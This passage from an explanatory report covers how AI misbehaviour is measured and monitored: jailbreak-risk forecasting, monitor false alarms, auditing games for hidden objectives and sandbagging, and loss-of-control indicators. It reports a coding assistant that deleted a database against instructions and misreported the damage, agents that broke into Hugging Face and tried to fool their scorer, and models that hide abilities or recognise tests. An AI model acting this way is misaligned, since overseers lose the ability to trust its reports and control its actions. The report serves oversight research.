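| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ Q | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
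| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

A maker that tried each of its 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no bad output. But the forecast is that 100,000 prompts will probably include one that produces the bad output about once in 60 attempts. Someone who finds that prompt can repeat it until the bad output appears.

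Jones and colleagues tested the method on instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been off by much more. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. Overestimates are safer, since an underestimate may lead a maker to release a dangerous model.

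These forecasts are more useful as warnings than as measurements. Jones and colleagues checked them only on samples up to about a thousand times larger than the test, and a forecast for a popular chatbot would have to extrapolate much further. They also assumed that later prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts, an assumption attackers are likely to break because they look for prompts that nobody has tested.

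### Monitors and false alarms

After release, a maker can have software check every output. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90 percent of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones. For a million outputs, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad outputs | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 good outputs | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or fewer than 1 in 100. In general, if π is the share of outputs that are bad, r the share of bad outputs that the monitor catches and f the share of good ones it wrongly flags, then

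share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When bad outputs are rare, even a small f produces far more false alarms than real ones.

Published scores can hide how many of a detector's alarms would be false when failures are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests a detector on agent runs, 87 percent of which had failed, and 97 to 99 percent of its alarms were real. At a setting that catches 63 percent of failures and wrongly flags 10 percent of good runs, only a quarter of the alarms would be real if 5 percent of runs failed, and 6 percent if 1 percent failed. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that test sets generally contain far more misuse than real traffic does. It recommends choosing a monitor's threshold by the share of harmless traffic it flags, which a company can measure and plan for.

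A second monitor can help by checking the 10,089 outputs the first one flagged. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, it would flag 81 bad outputs and about 100 good ones, so nearly half the remaining alarms would be real. Two monitors built from similar models probably make many of the same mistakes, which would make the improvement smaller.

A monitor that judges single outputs poorly may still detect a change in the failure rate. If bad outputs become ten times as common, alarms rise from 10,089 to 10,890 per million, much more than chance would produce. But alarms would rise by a similar amount if the monitor began to flag 1.08 percent of good outputs instead of 1 percent, perhaps because users had started asking about a new subject. To tell which happened, staff can read a random 500 of the flagged outputs. About 4 would be bad if only the monitor had changed,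 and about 41 if the system had. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) notes that the share of messages a monitor blocks does not measure its errors, which a company can estimate only from examples whose correct labels it knows.

Missed failures are harder to count. In the example, the unflagged outputs include 10 bad ones, or about 1 in 99,000, so staff would probably have to read tens of thousands to find one. They can instead plant known bad outputs and count how many the monitor catches. But this tests only the kinds of failure they think to plant, so a monitor that catches 90 percent of planted insults may still miss every fake citation.

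### Failures nobody thought to measure

The other methods also detect only what someone has chosen to look for. The steering test in the example detected the missing medical warnings only because the maker had decided to count them. A comparison group reveals a difference, such as Twitter's political gap, only when someone looks for it, and forecasting a rare behaviour requires someone to specify it first.

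A company can miss a problem even when someone there has thought of it. When OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o, its researchers were already studying how models mirror users and how users come to rely on them emotionally. According to OpenAI, that work was not yet part of the launch process. The company then began adding a test for flattery, but this test could not have detected the goblins.

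A maker can detect more kinds of changes by comparing everything it can count in the old and new outputs, such as how often each of 20,000 words appears. If it investigates every difference that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time, it will have about 1,000 false leads. With a threshold of one in a million, it will usually have none, and a large enough sample would still show the rise in mentions of goblins. But comparing word counts would miss pension advice that had become worse while using the same words.

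People who read randomly chosen answers without a checklist might notice that kind of change, but only if they knew enough about pensions to recognise bad advice. After overruling testers who had doubts about GPT-4o, OpenAI committed to letting judgements like theirs block a launch.

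## Inspecting models and auditing from outside

To test whether its staff can find a fault they haven't been told about, a maker can have one team plant a fault and others search for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to give whatever answers its reward models tended to overrate, and not to reveal that it was doing so. In a later version of the test, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips, and the auditor had to find the one objective behind them.

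*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original game succeeded. The teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data. The training data mattered most. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of this data, and that the team without them failed. Anthropic explains that the interpretability tools also worked mainly by leading auditors from an odd habit back to the training documents the model had learned it from.

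A maker has its own training data, but the harmful examples may be very rare, or no particular examples may be responsible. Anthropic therefore repeated the game without the data. Automated auditors that could read plain-language descriptions of the model's internal activity found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with under 3 percent for auditors with other tools. If attempts were independent and each had a 15 percent chance of success, ten would include at least one correct answer about 80 percent of the time. But about eight or nine of the answers would be wrong, and the maker would have to work out which to believe.

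The descriptions can be false. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims by rewarding accuracy for a short period at the end of training. When they rewarded it throughout training, the descriptions became vague. None of their improvements made the descriptions better at revealing that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They cite another study in which several such tools were no more useful than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour.

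### How often auditors succeed

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
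|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Unusual ways of prompting, which it had to use by itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same methods, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Summaries of an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

Extra tools could do harm. Pushing models toward honesty made them confess to faults they did not have, and agents wasted time on those. Agents also never tried one effective method in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools that read the models' internals helped with some models, but the best prompting methods did better overall.

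The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent with the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even the hardest may be too easy to audit, because deliberately training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually. Another reason for caution is that the auditing agent in *How to train your model organism* (2026) was much better at finding planted racial bias than age bias, and did best with models that readily put their bias into words.

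Another approach is to train a model to describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of a model with known behaviours and trained a single add-on that caused each version to report its own. The add-on raised the agent's success on the *AuditBench* models to 59 percent, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool in their comparison. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 percent for their best tool. A replica of the model from the 2025 game reported 16 of its 52 odd behaviours with the add-on and two without it. Even with the add-on, it never reported the goal that connected them. A maker with those 16 reports could suppress each reported behaviour without removing the goal.

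Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behavior, so its success rates do not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included normal models as well. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they concealed an ability during a test. The auditors caught one of those two, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models. With more access they classified two of the five correctly, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin. A maker that acted on an audit like the first one would have withdrawn three sound models and released one that sandbagged. However, one team and five models are far too few to estimate an error rate.

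### When a model recognises a test

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. In an invented example, a maker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model is unsafe. A safe model always passes the test, and an unsafe one that does not recognise the test passes 20 percent of the time. In that case, a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to about 2 percent. If an unsafe model usually recognises the test and so passes 80 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8 percent. Repeating the test helps little if the model recognises it every time.

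*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real conversations by showing them a mixture of transcripts and asking which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. These models had been asked to look for tests, which is different from suspecting one unprompted. Anthropic looked for unprompted suspicion in descriptions of Claude's internal activity and found signs of it on 26 percent of the problems in a common programming test and in under 1 percent of real conversations.

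Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they did when they didn't mention it. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That decision was sensible if the evaluator had no other evidence, since the test results alone could not show whether recognition had affected them.

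### What outsiders can learn

Anyone can query a chatbot and compare its answers, as The New York Times did with Grok's politics. This requires no permission, and other people can repeat it. But an outsider may be testing a different product from the one most people use. Someone who tested only Grok's business version, for example, would have missed the political shift on X. Feeds are harder to query because each depends on a user's history. Researchers can create artificial accounts, but scripted clicks don't closely match how a person behaves.

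Donated data solves part of that problem. Volunteers install a browser extension that records what they see, or download their own data and send it to researchers. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter worked this way. But volunteers may differ from other users, and the company may object. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements through volunteers' browsers, saying the project broke its rules on data collection.

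People already publish many of their conversations with chatbots. If the transcripts are genuine, they can establish that a failure happens, but not how often, because people share the strange ones.

Researchers who cooperate with the company get things they could not get otherwise, such as random assignment and internal records. The outside researchers who examined the July 2026 break-in could read the agents' transcripts only because OpenAI let them. But the company also influences which questions researchers can ask. University researchers accepted that limitation when they worked with Meta on studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Michael Wagner, the academic who observed the project, considered the research sound but described the arrangement as "independence by permission".

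### The ranking that changed during the study

In one of these studies, published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen, consenting users a chronological feed for three months from late September 2020. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users with the ranked feed. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

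For much of that time, Facebook's ranking included emergency measures that the company had introduced around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in a 2024 letter to *Science* that these measures reduced misinformation in the feeds of the comparison group. Readers could therefore have concluded that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation, when the study had partly measured an emergency version.

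Suppose untrustworthy sources make up 6 percent of a chronological feed, 8 percent of an ordinarily ranked feed and 4 percent of a feed under emergency ranking. A study during the emergency would find that ranking cuts such content by a third, but in an ordinary month ranking would increase it by a third. Random assignment cannot prevent the error of applying the emergency result to ordinary months, because the three months studied can be atypical even when the two groups of users are comparable.

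Despite the criticism, the experiment is still good evidence of what happened to those users in those months, and its finding on attitudes may well hold at other times. But auditors need a dated record of every major ranking change, and ideally a second measurement in a quieter period. The emergency measures are also relevant to the question of control, because they suggest that Facebook could reduce misinformation when it was willing to accept the drawbacks.

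The EU's Digital Services Act has made outside researchers less dependent on companies' goodwill. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether their services, including recommender systems, create risks to such things as elections, public health and fundamental rights. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance and publish the report. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can demand internal data to study these risks, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. Researchers who meet certain conditions can get publicly accessible data without vetting.

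These rights cover data that a platform holds, which can include the results of past experiments. They do not oblige the platform to run new experiments. A researcher could ask for the dates and effects of emergency ranking changes, but would still need the company's cooperation to show a random group of users a different feed.

### Warning signs of a larger loss

Some researchers look for signs that a much more serious loss of control is approaching. These signs may be evidence that the maker has already lost some control, or only that the system is capable of escaping it. For example, a maker might still be able to retrain or shut down a model that is good at deception.

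Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. Their paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes seven indicators:

- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to follow the intended ones.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users or influencing operators.
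- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs.
- **Self-preserving behaviour:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or other resources beyond the permitted limits.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training.
- **Drift:** gradually losing alignment over the course of its use.

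Most of these describe what a system does or tends to do, and leave open whether its maker can correct it. In one documented case, a coding assistant wiped a company's database against instructions, created over 4,000 fake user records, and wrongly reported that nobody could undo the deletion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The operator had certainly lost control of one goal for a while, but the assistant's motives are less clear, since a language model can also be wrong about whether a deletion is reversible.

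Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose warning levels from 0 to 5, but take no position on the current level. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 covers signs such as strategic concealment, measurable harm, or three indicators in a single case. Only level 5, where corrective measures no longer work, requires a lasting loss of control. The July break-in is difficult to place because the scale mixes where something happened with how bad it was. The break-in began in a controlled test, as at level 1, but the agents attacked a real company and falsified some records, as at level 4.

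Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, turn similar concerns into a number. They used 29 tasks to score 13 models on misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E), each from 0 to 1, and multiplied the results:

loss-of-control score = M × C × E

They multiply the three scores because they assume a dangerous system needs all three factors, so a zero on any factor makes the total zero. The totals ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. They are not probabilities, and multiplying makes them lower than the individual scores. A model that scores 0.39 on every factor gets a total of 0.06, and one that scores 0.55 gets 0.17.

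The score predicted failures in simulations fairly well. Huang and colleagues ran 400 test cases, counting a failure when an agent completed a harmful task without being detected by a monitoring model. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. The correlation was 0.57 for individual models in specific scenarios, so the score is better for ranking models than for predicting which situations will lead to failures.

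In some of these failures, the person giving the instructions still controls the agent. In one published example, the agent kept a secret copy of dangerous software, as instructed. In Korinek's terms, this would be a failure of social control rather than direct control. The simulations therefore measure agents' ability and willingness to do harm, and real losses of control might follow a different pattern.

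In the same study, Huang and colleagues also tried to fix a model, and the results are better evidence about control. They retrained Qwen3.5-27B on the motives where it had scored worst, and its failure rate fell from 32 to 25 percent with little loss of general ability. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect lowered the rate to 22 percent. Someone with access to this model could move its output in the intended direction, but not very far.

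### Watching from public sources

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts and listed 12 traces that a system outside human control might leave. They rated published transcripts of manipulative or disobedient behaviour, and output that goes far beyond what a task requires, as both valuable and feasible to collect. Network traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models is also promising, since an escaped agent would probably depend on one of them, but cloud companies hold most of that information. Activity at an inhuman pace is less useful because it is easy to mimic.

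Such traces can come from real losses of control, so they are more direct evidence than a test score. But an outsider seldom knows what the maker or user asked for, so an agent that posts thousands of messages may be disobeying its instructions or following them exactly. Bollinger and colleagues accept that loss of control cannot be detected in real time or with high confidence from public sources alone, and they had no confirmed case on which to test their methods. The posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki were public, but establishing what had gone wrong required OpenAI's confirmation and explanation.

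Bollinger and colleagues also describe a loss of control that would not show up in records of the agent's behaviour. As an agent proves useful, people check its work less carefully and gradually hand it decisions they never meant to give up. To detect this, a company has to observe its reviewers. If they used to reject 10 percent of an agent's proposals and now reject 1 percent, either the agent has improved or the reviewers have stopped reading the proposals. Planting some bad proposals would help the company tell which.

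### What companies have to report

Much of this evidence reaches the public only if a company discloses it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents. According to the California State Senate, they must report within 15 days, to the governor's emergency office rather than to the public. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* reports that every three months developers must also send that office their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

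Booth reported in July that the law did not compel OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in, because an incident counts only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. That is the threshold for a catastrophic risk, but it is not the whole test. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a part of the definition that covers unauthorised access to a model's weights if it "results in death, bodily injury". The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

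- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

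So a loss of control that injures one person is reportable. The July break-in caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. The provision on deception comes closest to covering it, because the agents were trying to fool the software that scored them. But OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the provision applies, and it could argue that a scorer is not one of its safety controls or that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

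New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force in July. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require reports within 72 hours. According to Booth, it has the same threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored it, says the version the legislature passed would have covered the break-in, and blames lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Booth that under both laws "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported."

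A high threshold spares the office that receives reports from handling every chatbot error, which would teach it little, but a law could set a lower one and still keep the number of reports manageable. For instance, it could require a report whenever a model enters another organisation's systems without permission. Anthropic found only a handful of such runs when it searched its own records, so there would be few reports, and each would concern an event that had already harmed or endangered an outsider.

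Reporting is also too slow to serve as an alarm. The intrusion at Hugging Face was over before OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20. OpenAI told the public on July 21, but if SB 53 had applied, it could have waited until August 4 to tell the state.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. SB 53, which became law two months later, sets a threshold for reporting but not for stopping a system or calling for help. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers agree on escalation procedures in advance and practise them. In June, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders advised that there was no need to stop. A written rule that any unapproved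 internet access ends a test would have overridden that advice.
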